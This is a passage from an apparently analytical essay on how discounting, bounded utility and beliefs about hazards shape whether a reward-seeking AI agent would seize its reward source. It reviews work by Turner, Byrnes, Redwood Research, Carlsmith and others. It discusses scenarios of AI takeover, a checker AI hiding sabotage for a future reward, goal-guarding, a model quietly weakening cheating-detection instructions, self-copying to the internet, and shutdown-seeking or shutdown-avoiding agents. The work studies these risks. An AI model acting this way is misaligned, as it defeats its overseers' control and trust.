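*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ = 1, meaning no discounting, and that researchers rarely try other values. The sum of rewards stays finite because every episode ends. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a set-up in which a model repeatedly acts, for example by using a software tool, and observes the result, then gets a single reward when the interaction ends. *EPO* (2025) uses the same scheme in two simulated environments, where every turn shares a final reward of 1 or 0.

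If the only reward is R at the end of T turns, the return at turn t is γᵀ⁻ᵗR. At γ = 1, every action gets full credit however long the episode lasts. At γ = 0.95, the first action gets 63 per cent of R in an episode of 10 turns and 23 per cent in one of 30. *ProCredit* (2026) calls this a "length tax". Raising γ from 0.95 to 1 improved its three models' task-completion scores by about 3, 10 and 13 points, with the largest gain for the largest model. At γ = 0.95, the two smaller models also produced episodes 9 and 20 per cent shorter than under a standard training method. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) treats γ as a setting for how concise a model's answers should be.

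One exception is *Kevin* (2025), which trained a model to write programs for graphics processors and revise each one over eight turns, with a score at every turn. Adding up later scores with γ = 0.4, which gives the last turn less than 0.2 per cent of the first turn's weight, produced the best results over eight turns. *Kevin* used this value because it led the model to write better programs, so it is weak evidence of how the model would weigh a distant payoff in some other setting.

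Training with γ = 1 uses the finite-horizon sum, which stops at the end of the episode, so it also doesn't show that the model is infinitely patient. The length of the episode determines how far ahead rewards count, as γ does elsewhere, and the large AI companies publish little about how long their training episodes are.

### Whether a trained agent wants reward

Alexander Turner, whose theorems about power concern agents that act optimally, has also argued that trained agents do not aim at reward by default. In his view, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If developers reward a robot for putting trash away, training strengthens the patterns that make it notice trash, pick it up and carry it to the bin. The robot ends up steering towards a tidy room, and it doesn't need to have any idea of reward, let alone value it, for this to happen.

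If the robot later becomes clever enough to understand its reward button, it has a reason to leave the button alone. Pressing it would strengthen the habit of pressing, so the robot's later self would care less about trash and the room would end up dirtier. The argument depends on the robot not finding the button early in training, when a few accidental presses could make pressing one of the things it values.

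A commenter suggested a way to test this. A simulated agent does a simple task near its starting point, and a machine elsewhere then sets a row of buttons whose pattern determines the reward. The machine rewards the agent according to its work 99 times in 100 and at random otherwise, so an agent that cared only about reward would set the buttons itself if it could do so reliably and with little effort. The commenter expected a simple learner never to touch the buttons if a wrong pattern carried a large penalty. He expected many agents that plan with a model of the world to learn to set them, and agents designed to explore thoroughly to do so more reliably. Turner said he would make similar predictions. These predictions suggest that Turner's argument is strongest for simple learners and weakest for agents that search widely for reward, but neither he nor the commenter offered results.

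When Turner's argument holds, the condition qγᵈ > p doesn't describe the agent's choice at any γ, because p and q measure reward, which the agent doesn't value. An agent that values tidy rooms may still weigh a tidy room today against one next year, and may seek power to keep rooms tidy. But holding down a reward button doesn't tidy any rooms, so the permanent source has no appeal in itself.

Steven Byrnes makes a different claim in his 2025 essay *Reward button alignment*, that developers can make an AI want button presses if they set out to. He has in mind an AI that learns somewhat as he thinks the brain does. It has a model of the world and a value function, which estimates how much reward each situation will lead to, and it makes plans to reach situations with high estimates.

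Byrnes compares the button to an addictive drug. People get addicted by taking a drug rather than just hearing about it, and the AI has to experience a few presses. It should already understand the world fairly well, and it should see each press on video just before the reward arrives, so that it associates the two. Its developers should also weaken or remove other sources of reward, such as built-in curiosity. A few presses are enough because the AI can plan. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed millions of rewards to get good at Go, but a person who has had one delicious meal at a restaurant can work out how to get another.

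Byrnes describes how to build an agent that wants its button pressed. As he has pointed out, this doesn't contradict Turner, who denies that every trained agent will want that. Byrnes also distinguishes wanting the press from wanting reward, just as a hungry person wants to eat without thinking about reward signals in the brain.

What the agent learns to want can change even if γ and the rewards stay the same. In a variant that Byrnes discusses, the AI sends an email, the developers pause it while they read and score the email, and the reward then arrives without the AI seeing a button press. The AI therefore comes to find sending a good email satisfying, rather than wanting the press. Byrnes considers this plan dangerous too, since he expects the AI to try to copy itself onto the internet and gain power there, but its aim would differ from that of the AI that watched the button.

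He is much less sure what an AI with a visible button would do once it had gained control, because such an AI chooses a plan by extrapolating from its current value function and corrects that function only after carrying out the plan, using the reward it got. It might force people to press the button, drug them so that they want to, build a robot to press it, or build more buttons. He thinks it would probably want to get rid of most or all humans, who could otherwise interfere.

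Training usually corrects the agent's estimate of a situation's value by moving it towards the reward just received plus the discount factor, γ, times the estimate for the next situation. At γ = 0.99, an agent that held its button down for long enough would learn to value doing so at 1/(1 − γ) = 100. But before its first attempt, its estimate is a guess based on a few presses by people, and might be 2 or 2,000. Whether it tries depends on that guess. If the attempt can't be undone, the correction comes too late, and an agent that avoids the button, as some people avoid drugs, never gets one. On this account, the earlier calculations give the values the agent would eventually learn from experience, which may differ greatly from its estimates when it makes the choice.

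One reader doubted that the AI would keep wanting the button. Human addicts often want to stop wanting their drug, the reader argued, and a clever AI might likewise come to see the button as foreign to its other goals and remove the desire. Byrnes replied that addicts feel this way because the drug competes with their other desires, which his recipe removes. He compared the result to depression, in which everything a person used to enjoy loses its appeal.

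### How far a reward-seeker looks

Even if training does produce an agent that wants reward, the agent may want it only for the current episode or for a broader self, such as every copy of the model. A 2026 online essay calls these on-episode and beyond-episode reward-seeking. An on-episode reward-seeker, like the narrow agent above, wants the reward that will reinforce its current action.

The essay gives several reasons why a model might start out with the broader aim. Language models learn from texts that refer to an AI by name, as though all its copies were one individual, and developers train them to have a consistent character. When such a model begins to seek reward, it may count every copy's reward as its own. The evidence for this is weak. Researchers deliberately built a model that cheated for reward and asked it to write instructions for detecting cheating. The model quietly made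 the instructions worse, though nobody would use them in that episode.

Training discourages the broader aim only when episodes interact. Suppose a model is rewarded in a separate episode for admitting how it cheated on an earlier task. A beyond-episode reward-seeker might hide the trick so that later copies could keep using it, and would score worse on the confession. Similarly, copies that share a programming project might help each other and do worse on their own parts. Training could then narrow the model's aim, or it could teach the model to act like an on-episode reward-seeker until training ends and so keep its broader aim. The essay calls the second outcome goal-guarding.

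The paper considers narrowing somewhat more likely than goal-guarding. The two aims share most of their structure, so a small change may be enough, while goal-guarding takes skill and extra reasoning. In favour of goal-guarding, a model that wants to reach deployment has a reason to pass its developers' tests, unlike an on-episode reward-seeker. Deployed copies could also spread the broader aim by leaving notes for one another.

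For near-future systems, the paper's tentative estimates are 55 per cent for on-episode reward-seekers, 25 per cent for beyond-episode ones that guard their goals and 20 per cent for beyond-episode ones that don't. These are judgements with no measurements behind them, and they assume that the model seeks reward. None of the arguments depends on the discount factor, and training at γ = 1 could produce any of the three kinds.

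An agent with a broad aim can still be impatient. The essay notes that a beyond-episode reward-seeker might care only about the near future. Such an agent could want reward for a million copies of itself over the next hour and have no interest in next year.

Redwood Research describes an agent with an even narrower aim, which chooses each action only to maximise that action's own return. If the only reward comes at the end and γ = 1, every action's return equals the reward for the whole episode, so this agent behaves exactly like an on-episode reward-seeker. At γ = 0.95, the two would differ, because an extra turn lowers the return of earlier actions without changing the final reward. MONA's training favours such agents, but Redwood Research cautions that it could also produce a mix of other drives.

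An on-episode reward-seeker also has to work out what counts as an episode. Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, which may be part of a conversation or span many conversations. Suppose an agent trains on episodes of 50 steps and seizing its button takes 100, with p = 0.1 and q = 0.5. It can't gain anything by trying during training. If it then treats a deployment of 10,000 steps as a single episode, cooperating is worth 1,000 and seizing the button is worth 4,950. The agent still wants only the reward for the current episode, but it is now willing to seize the button because it believes the episode is longer.

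Often nobody calculates reward after training, so it is unclear what an agent that wants reward will do. Redwood Research regards this as a real ambiguity, but thinks the agent may well act as if it were still in training. Applying the formulas would then require finding out what reward the agent imagines it will get, and when.

### Rewards from the distant future

The imagined reward could come far in the future. Redwood Research raises the possibility that a reward-seeker will help other AIs take over because it expects them to reward it afterwards. For example, developers might use one AI to check another's work for sabotage. If the AI under review later took over, it could reward the checker for not reporting the sabotage, using almost none of its resources. The checker might foresee this without the two communicating.

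Short episodes don't obviously prevent this. Suppose the developers have kept a record of the checker's episode, and years later the AI in control uses it to give that episode a high reward. The reward still belongs to the checker's own episode. In training, γ discounts reward by the number of steps within an episode, regardless of how long it takes someone to assign the reward. An agent that had learned to value reward on the episode, with no preference about the date, could find the offer attractive.

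Redwood Research treats the idea as speculative and notes that a checker may be too short-sighted to care about such a distant reward. As a precaution, it suggests developers might not keep records of the checker's work, so that nobody could later use them to reward it. In a stranger version, which Redwood credits to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, a short-sighted AI believes it is in a simulation run by a future AI that has already taken over and rewards it for helping.

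### Whether long episodes produce long-term goals

Longer episodes give a model that seeks reward within the episode more time to benefit from taking control. In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AIs might fake good behaviour to gain power, Carlsmith considers a model that trains on episodes lasting a month. If it wanted reward on the episode, it would have an incentive to support any attempt to seize the reward process that would increase its reward within the month. But even with month-long episodes, training cannot penalise a model for ignoring distant galaxies in the year five trillion, because nothing that happens then can affect the training. And it would penalise a model that gave up reward this month for the sake of those galaxies, just as it would with five-minute episodes.

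Carlsmith nevertheless thinks that long episodes make goals beyond the episode somewhat more likely. A model trained on long episodes gets used to reasoning about distant consequences and better at predicting them. If such a goal did arise, the model would already be able to do much of the thinking needed to pursue it. He also has a "very hazy" intuition that a model trained to care about a year is more likely than one trained to care about five minutes to start caring about the indefinite future. He doesn't know how to justify this, and doubts that "five minutes" is a meaningfully simpler idea than "a month".

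Training could also use short episodes to try to instil long-term goals. A company that wants a model to maximise next year's profit can't wait a year for each reward, so it might reward decisions that look likely to pay off. The model may then acquire a goal that extends far beyond its episodes, or it may learn to impress the people who assess it instead. Carlsmith adds that these assessments are crude and may not distinguish a model that wants the company to prosper honestly from one that wants profit at any cost, so they could instil a long-term goal that nobody intended.

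### How language models trade sooner against later

Several experiments have tried to measure patience directly by offering language models a choice between money now and more money later. In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025) asked 16 models to choose, on behalf of a user, between $100 immediately and a larger sum after a month, six months, a year or five years. They varied the larger sum in small steps, asked each question 20 times, and swapped the order of the options in half the trials. They then fitted an annual interest rate to each model's choices.

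The rates ranged from 3.8 per cent for GPT-5 mini to 11.4 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At the lower rate, a payment loses half its weight in about 18 years, and at the higher rate in about six. All but one model chose fairly consistently. In a further test with six models, Fish and colleagues varied the user's name among 36 options. The name made almost no difference, and the choice of model explained 97.9 per cent of the variation.

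The experiment doesn't show that a model would discount button presses at the same rate as money. The models were choosing for someone else, and money can earn interest, so a rate of 5 per cent may just be sound financial advice. Fish and colleagues leave open how far the rates carry over to other contexts. If the same rate did apply to button presses, 1 − γ would be only a few billionths for a model that acts once a second. That model would be thousands of times more patient than the agent that was willing to seize its button with one chance in a hundred.

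Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) found less stable preferences in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*. They gave 12 models choices between slightly less than 20 cents sooner and 20 cents later. They instructed each model to be either future-oriented or present-oriented, and estimated its discount factor from the point where it switched to the later payment. The estimate could range from 0.62 to 0.95. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini responded strongly to the instructions, and GPT-4o sometimes became less patient when told to think of the future. Some models gave the same answer every time, and others answered almost at random. When one sentence in a prompt can move the estimate across most of its range, the estimate reflects the prompt at least as much as the model.

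Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave language models a patience questionnaire designed for people. It treats a payment after d days as worth 1/(1 + kd) of an immediate one, so a payment loses half its value after 1/k days. For people, k was about 0.013, which means a payment lost half its value after about 77 days. For the language models, k was below 0.005, so the same loss took more than 200 days. Asking the models to reason step by step made a smaller one less patient and a larger one more patient.

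They also tested whether models take a deadline into account. The models chose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years for someone who needed the money within one to five years, so only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, the small model they studied most closely, chose the larger sum about half the time, mainly because of its position in the question. Out of 30 models, only leading commercial ones chose correctly at least 95 per cent of the time. A model that fails this test may not be weighing time at all. If so, its answers to other questions about delay reveal little about its patience.

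Rios-Sialer and colleagues changed the preference in Qwen3-4B without further training. They located the parts of the model that distinguish short-term from long-term options, and added a fixed pattern of numbers to its internal activity while it was running. The strongest useful setting multiplied the likelihood of the long-term answer relative to the short-term one by about 3.4. A model's apparent patience can therefore change while the γ used in its training stays the same.

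A single γ may be the wrong way to describe how patient a language model is. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that GPT-4o's choices closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, 1/(1 + kd), where d is the delay, and fitted constant discounting poorly. The hyperbolic fit improved in larger models, though the analysis left out models whose choices gave no consistent curve. At k = 0.005 per day, the first day of delay reduces a payment's value by 0.5 per cent, but one more day after 1,000 days reduces it by only 0.08 per cent. *LLM economicus* (2024) had fitted similar curves to earlier models and judged their choices about time more irrational than rational. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most of the models it tested, including several that reason at length before answering, didn't reliably become more willing to wait when the reward for waiting rose.

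Nearly all of these choices were also hypothetical. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their actions show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models and predicts that the two will diverge, since the models learn from text by people whose words and actions often differ. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that the size of the gap depends heavily on the method. When models could answer "it depends" to concrete scenarios, many did so consistently, and the correlation between their stated values and their choices fell to around zero or below.

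*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) required 20 models to carry out the tasks they picked, so their choices had real consequences. The models had broadly similar preferences, such as a liking for questions that ask them to explain a concept. This method comes closer to observing conduct, but it measures which tasks a model prefers, not how long it would wait for a preferred outcome.

A more direct test of patience would offer the agent control of its own reward. Redwood Research suggests "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer an AI full control of its training process inside an isolated computer. An on-episode reward-seeker should set its reward to the maximum, even if it knows that the developers will then decline to deploy it, because it has nothing to gain from later episodes. An agent that wanted more reward later might turn the offer down. But the test works only if the AI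 believes the offer, and it might suspect that the developers will interrupt it and train it not to accept again. If they did, it might learn to distrust such offers instead, and developers would then mistake an impatient agent for a patient or harmless one.

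## How small a chance of a permanent source is worth taking

If approval is certain to end and a seized source never ends, a patient enough agent will give up approval for any chance of seizing the source, however small. In the earlier example, with p = 0.9 and h = 0.001, approval is worth at most 900 presses, and an agent with an effective horizon above about 62,000 steps gives it up for a one in a hundred chance of seizing the source. For a one in a billion chance, it needs a horizon of about 620 billion steps, or 20,000 years for an agent that acts once a second.

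For any fixed γ, however, the source is worth at most 1/(1 − γ), so some chances are too small to take. At γ = 0.99999, the agent refuses any chance below about 0.009. People who fear an agent's patience and people who rely on its impatience therefore disagree about how close γ is to 1 and whether any source really lasts forever.

### Fanaticism

Philosophers call the willingness to take such bets fanaticism. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) defines it as the view that any chance of a large enough finite value, however tiny, is better than a smaller value for certain. In the paper's main example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bednets that are certain to save one life, or on research with a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the far future. Maximising expected value favours the research even at odds of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

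In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) call nearly the same view recklessness and show how a series of attractive trades leads to it. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. After 50,000 swaps, the chance of getting any extra life is less than 1 in 10²¹, and the person dies that night.

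Suppose the tickets give an agent steps of full reward instead of years. An agent that doesn't discount its rewards makes all 50,000 swaps, since each multiplies its expected total by 9.99. An agent with γ = 0.999 makes only four. It then has a 99.6 per cent chance of 10,000 steps of reward, worth about 996 after discounting. A fifth swap would lower the value to about 995, because the agent gives almost no weight to rewards after step 10,000. An agent with γ = 0.999999 makes seven swaps.

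Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of uncertain prospects has at least one of three unwelcome features:

- It is reckless.
- It is timid, meaning that in some cases no increase in a prize, however large, makes up for a slight fall in its probability.
- It sometimes ranks A above B and B above C, but not A above C.

The agent with γ = 0.999 is timid about how long its reward lasts, and that timidity is what stops it after four swaps.

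The obvious objection to fanaticism is that it seems absurd to give up a certain good for a gamble that will almost certainly yield nothing. Wilkinson replies that people judge small probabilities badly. In studies he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a 1 in a million chance, and people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss.

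The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that people live only once. Maximising expected value works well over many repetitions, but nobody can repeat a one-in-a-billion bet often enough to expect a win. Wilkinson accepts that this seems a good reason to refuse such bets when only your own life is at stake, but he finds it less convincing for moral choices, where many people's decisions add up. An agent seeking its own reward is closer to a person risking only their own life, especially if it can try only once. But Monton's objection concerns what an agent ought to maximise, and an agent that already maximises expected reward will take the bet.

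*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a blog post responding to Beckstead and Thomas, argues that people can set formal decision theory aside when it gives bad results. An idealised reward-maximiser can't, because its formula determines all its choices. Its designers would have to find a better formula in advance.

One option is for the agent to ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold. Beckstead and Thomas point out that this fails when every outcome is improbable. With h = 0.001, for example, the chance that approval ends at any particular step is at most 1 in 1,000, so an agent that ignored outcomes with a probability below 1 in 500 would ignore every possible duration of approval. In their repaired version, the agent ignores only the best and worst extremes of each prospect, except when breaking ties. But with a threshold of 0.00001, it would still give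 up any finite reward for a 0.000011 chance of a large enough one.

Wilkinson argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism faces a dilemma. Suppose that no prize makes a one-in-a-million chance better than 900 presses for certain. There are two possibilities:

- Some prize makes that chance better than one press for certain. Multiplying both sides by 900 then reverses the ranking, though only the scale has changed.
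- No prize makes it better than even the smallest certain reward. There must then be two probabilities, as close together as one likes, such that no prize at the lower one is better than a minute prize at the higher one.

Wilkinson finds both results more absurd than fanaticism. The first is easier to accept for an agent whose designers want it to lose interest in ever larger amounts of reward. A rule with this feature may be a reasonable safeguard even if it is a poor theory of moral value.

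### If the seized source can fail

A source that never ends may be physically impossible. Wilkinson's example draws on the physicist Freeman Dyson, who argued in 1979 that a computer could run forever on finite energy by hibernating from time to time, if the universe had a particular structure. Wilkinson also cites work by Anders Sandberg arguing that our universe doesn't appear to have that structure.

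If the seized source has a hazard rate of h′, its value is

seizing = qγᵈ/(1 − γ(1 − h′))

As γ approaches 1, this approaches q/h′, the chance of success times the average number of steps that the source lasts. Cooperation still approaches p/h. An extremely patient agent therefore seizes only if

q/h′ > p/h

or, equivalently, if q is greater than p × h′/h. The table uses p = 0.9 and h = 0.001, so that cooperation is worth 900 in the limit.

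| Hazard of seized source, h′ | Average duration in steps | Value of seizing at q = 0.01 | Smallest chance worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | endless | no limit | any above 0 |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.009 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.09 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.9 |

At h′ = 0.00001 and q = 0.01, the agent seizes the source if it is patient enough. With 100 steps of preparation, it needs an effective horizon of about 620,000 steps, ten times as long as it would need if the source never ended. At h′ = 0.0001 and the same q, it cooperates at every γ, because even when γ is close to 1, where the seized source's longer life counts most, seizing is worth only 100, compared with 900 for cooperating.

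A small hazard is therefore enough to rule out fanaticism. It also lets people make cooperation more attractive to a very patient agent, because the chance of success that the agent requires doubles if either approval lasts twice as long or a seized button is twice as likely to fail at each step. Increasing approval helps much less when the supervisor is already generous, since raising p from 0.9 to 1 increases the required chance by only a ninth.

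### If the agent doesn't know the hazard

An agent that has never held the button can only guess how long it would last. Suppose that it gives a probability of 99 per cent to h′ = 0.001, just under 1 per cent to h′ = 0.000001, and one in a million to h′ = 0. The value of a successfully seized button is then the sum of three parts, one for each possibility:

| 1 − γ | From h′ = 0.001 | From h′ = 0.000001 | From h′ = 0 |
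|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 0.0001 | 900 | 99 | 0.01 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 989 | 5,000 | 1 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 990 | 9,900 | 100 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 990 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10⁻¹² | 990 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

At γ = 0.99, nearly all the value comes from the most likely hazard. As γ approaches 1, the slowest-decaying possibility dominates, even though the agent puts the odds against it at a million to one. With q = 0.01, the three parts of the value must total 90,000 before seizing beats approval worth 900. They reach that total when 1 − γ falls to about 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹, an effective horizon of about 1,700 years at one step per second.

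The agent is fanatical again because it hasn't completely ruled out a permanent source. Beckstead and Thomas call the extreme case infinity obsession, in which an agent prefers any chance of an infinite payoff to any guaranteed finite one. Only definitive evidence that the infinite payoff is impossible would change such an agent's mind.

But approval might also last forever. If the agent thinks approval and a seized source could each be permanent, then as γ approaches 1 it compares p times the probability that approval is permanent with q times the probability that a successfully seized source is. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.01, it seizes the source only if the second probability is more than 90 times the first.

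The way the agent spreads its uncertainty also matters. Suppose that it considers all hazards between 0 and 1 equally likely, without giving h′ = 0 a probability of its own. The chance that a seized button still works at its tth step is then 1/t, the same pattern of survival that earlier gave a mortal agent an infinite expected total. For a discounting agent, holding the button is worth

(1/γ) × ln(1/(1 − γ))

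This also grows without limit as γ approaches 1, but extremely slowly. It is about 7 at γ = 0.999 and 14 at γ = 0.999999. A 0.01 chance of this button is better than approval worth 900 only if 1 − γ is about 10⁻³⁹⁰⁰⁰ or smaller. An agent with these beliefs is fanatical in theory, but no realistic degree of patience would make it act that way.

Without discounting, this button resembles the St Petersburg gamble, a bet whose expected payoff is infinite even though every possible payoff is finite. Beckstead and Thomas show that recklessness leads to such gambles even without assuming that agents maximise expected value. Whatever the agent won, it would rather trade its winnings for a new gamble, so it would regret every possible result.

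Experience can also make an agent more confident that its reward will last. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) study AIXI and related agents that can die, which means receiving no more observations or rewards. Since an agent never observes its own death, surviving a risky step can only make a safe world seem more likely. They prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of dying approaches 0 the longer it survives, whatever the true risk. For example, an agent that starts with even odds between no risk and a 1 per cent risk per step will, after surviving 500 steps, be 99.3 per cent sure that there is no risk.

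A long period of approval can favour cooperation. If the end of approval would also be the end of the agent, the agent becomes more confident over time that approval will continue, but learns nothing about the button it has never held. Martin and colleagues give the example of an agent that never jumps off a cliff and so keeps believing that a jump could kill it. A cooperating agent could likewise keep believing that trying to take the button would be fatal. An agent that already controls the button could also become overconfident and guard it less carefully than the real dangers warrant.

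### Putting a ceiling on utility

Bounded utility is the usual way to prevent fanaticism. The agent's utility rises with its total reward but never exceeds a fixed limit. For example, the utility of a total reward of x could be

u(x) = x/(x + 1,000)

Suppose the utility of n presses is n/(n + 1,000), which is 0.5 at 1,000 presses and 0.9 at 9,000, and never reaches 1. If approval is certain to bring 900 presses, cooperating has a utility of 0.47. If a failed attempt to seize the button brings no presses, the expected utility of seizing it can't exceed the chance of success. The agent therefore cooperates unless that chance is above 0.47, even if the button would last forever. Bostrom's tokens rely on the same principle.

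Discounting also caps total value, at 1/(1 − γ), but only because no single reward exceeds 1. An agent that could choose the size of its rewards as well as their frequency would be fanatical even at γ = 0.5, because a large enough reward makes up for any delay and any small probability. A bound on utility limits the value of both large rewards and many rewards.

The bound doesn't limit how much the agent will give up to protect reward it still expects to receive. Suppose an agent with this utility expects a billion presses, with a one-in-a-million risk of getting none. It would give up as many as 474 million presses to reduce that risk to one in ten million, while an agent that just added up its rewards would give up only 900. Near the bound, extra presses add almost no utility, so the agent raises its expected utility mainly by reducing the risk of getting none.

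Beckstead and Thomas illustrate the same extreme caution with a coin toss between a very long happy life and about an hour of misery. An agent near its bound would refuse to extend the happy life from 10¹⁰ to 10⁸⁰ years if this added one second to the misery.

Nobody can remove rewards already received from the agent's lifetime total. After a billion presses, the agent has at most about a millionth of its utility left to gain. It might still act, because its record of those presses could be wrong. One more press is worth about 10¹² times as much to an agent that has received none as to one that has received a billion. A one-in-a-billion doubt about the record could therefore affect its choices more than everything it is nearly sure of. Beckstead and Thomas describe a similar case, in which people in a utopia direct their efforts at the remote possibility that their history books conceal a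 terrible past.

Past reward can also make the agent willing to gamble on a much smaller chance of success. Suppose it can have 900 more presses for certain, or a chance q of a million more. With no past reward, it takes the gamble if q is above 0.47. After a million presses, it takes the gamble if q is above about 0.0018.

This is a version of what Wilkinson calls the Egyptology Objection. He argues that a present choice shouldn't depend on how well life went in ancient Egypt, which the choice can't affect, and that rejecting fanaticism leads to this kind of dependence. Russell (2021) examines a related argument by Beckstead and Thomas in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson defends the Egyptology argument against objections from Russell and others. When the dependence is on the agent's own known past, a designer can avoid it with a different curve.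 With u(x) = 1 − e^(−x/1,000), past presses shrink the gains from both options by the same factor, so they don't affect the choice.

### Why the zero point matters

Adding the same amount to every reward normally doesn't change an agent's choices. Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *On the Computability of AIXI* that this holds if the environment is certain never to end. If people can switch the agent off, it collects the added amount more times by following a plan that keeps it running longer.

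A patient agent cooperates when p = 0.9, h = 0.001, q = 0.01 and h′ = 0.0001. Suppose that seizing takes no preparation, and that people switch the agent off as soon as approval ends, the seized source ends or an attempt fails. Cooperation then keeps the agent running for 1,000 steps on average. Seizing succeeds with probability 0.01 and then keeps it running for 10,000 steps on average, so the expected running time is 100 steps. If the designers add a constant c to every reward, cooperation is worth 1,000 × (0.9 + c) and seizing is worth 100 × (1 + c).

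| Constant added | Range of rewards | Cooperation | Seizing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 2 | 1,900 | 200 | cooperate |
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 900 | 100 | cooperate |
| −0.9 | −0.9 to 0.1 | 0 | 10 | seize |
| −1 | −1 to 0 | −100 | 0 | seize |

With rewards from −1 to 0, the agent averages −0.1 per step by cooperating. If it tries to seize the button, it gets 0 at every step if it succeeds and is switched off if it fails, which also counts as 0. It would do equally well by switching itself off. Adding a large positive constant to the rewards instead makes the agent favour whichever plan keeps it running longer. Here that plan is cooperation, but it would be trying to seize the button if the button lasted a million steps on average.

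The reversal happens only if the agent stops receiving rewards when people switch it off. If the agent kept running without approval, it would receive the constant at those steps too, and its choice would stay the same.

Martin and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. They first show that, for an agent that maximises expected reward, death is equivalent to entering a state with a reward of 0 forever, even if nobody included such a state in the agent's model of the world. They then show that, with rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that knows exactly how its environment works avoids any action that means certain death, as long as another action offers some reward. If the designers shift the range to between −1 and 0, the agent seeks death, because living now brings negative reward and 0 is the highest reward possible instead of the lowest.

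They tentatively suggest using this as a safeguard. An agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself once it was capable enough, so people wouldn't need to specify in advance which behaviour should trigger a shutdown. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would pose its own risk. In the example above, it might attack its supervisors' control of the button because it expected to fail.

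### A definition that assumes survival

The standard definition of AIXI's value over an endless future has a further problem, which Leike and Hutter identified. It counts only the rewards in histories that continue forever. In their example, one action gives a reward of 1, and then the environment ends. Another gives a very small reward, and then the environment continues forever with no more reward. An agent using this definition chooses the second action, because the definition gives no value to a reward if the environment later ends.

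The same definition would make even an impatient agent fanatical about a permanent source. Suppose the agent ends when approval ends. With h = 0.001, approval is certain to end eventually, so cooperation has a value of 0 at every γ. A one-in-a-billion chance of seizing an endless source has a positive value, so the agent takes it even at γ = 0.5.

Leike and Hutter avoid this with a recursive definition, which weights each reward by the probability that the agent receives it, whatever happens afterwards. They adopt it mainly because it allows a nearly optimal version of the agent to be approximated by computation, and they decline to debate whether an environment can really end. Under this definition, the agent with γ = 0.5 values cooperation at about 1.8 and the one-in-a-billion chance at no more than 0.000000002, so it cooperates.

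## Whether an impatient agent stays impatient

An agent's impatience protects its supervisors only while it lasts. With a constant discount factor γ, an agent that today prefers earning approval to controlling the reward source will still prefer it tomorrow if its circumstances don't change. Under other ways of discounting, an agent may drop a plan as the time to carry it out approaches, or become more patient as it ages.

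### Plans that don't survive the wait

An agent is time-consistent if its later self still wants to carry out the plan its earlier self chose. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked when people who are free to reconsider a plan will keep to it if nothing unexpected happens. His example is the pleasure of drinking champagne on 26 September. Someone may give that pleasure extra weight because the date is his birthday, which matters equally in March and in August, or he may give it more weight as the date gets closer.

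Strotz proved that if weights depend only on delay, an agent keeps to its plans only if it discounts geometrically, meaning that each extra step of delay multiplies the weight by the same factor γ. An agent chooses between two future rewards by comparing their weighted values. If the ratio of the two weights changes as the rewards approach, the agent will reverse its preference between some pair of rewards. Only geometric discounting keeps that ratio fixed.

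Hyperbolic discounting breaks this rule. In its simplest form, a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1 + t). Suppose an agent can have a reward of 1, or a reward of 2 five steps later:

| Steps until the smaller reward | Value of the smaller reward | Value of the larger reward | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.125 | larger |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | either |
| 0 | 1 | 0.333 | smaller |

When the choice is ten steps away, the agent plans to wait for the larger reward, but it takes the smaller one once that is available immediately. A geometric discounter never switches, because its preference is the same at every distance. It prefers the larger reward if γ is above about 0.87 and the smaller one if γ is below that.

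Inconsistency also makes planning harder. The usual way to compute a best plan is to work backwards from the end. This relies on Bellman's principle of optimality, under which the rest of a best plan is still the best plan from any later point. *On Time-Consistent Solution to Time-Inconsistent Linear-Quadratic Optimal Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2017) notes that this principle fails under hyperbolic discounting.

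### Planning to seize and never starting

The weights 1/(1 + t) add up to infinity, so they can't rank two endless streams of reward. A slightly steeper version, which gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/((1 + t)(2 + t)), can rank them because its weights add up to 1. The weights from delay n onwards add up to 1/(n + 1).

Take the usual case of p = 0.1, q = 0.5 and d = 100. If the agent works for approval for s more steps and then starts preparing to seize the button, its value is

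p(1 − 1/(s + 1)) + q/(s + d + 1)

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Start now | 0.0050 |
| Start in 24 steps | 0.1000 |
| Start in 80 steps | 0.1015 |
| Never start | 0.1000 |

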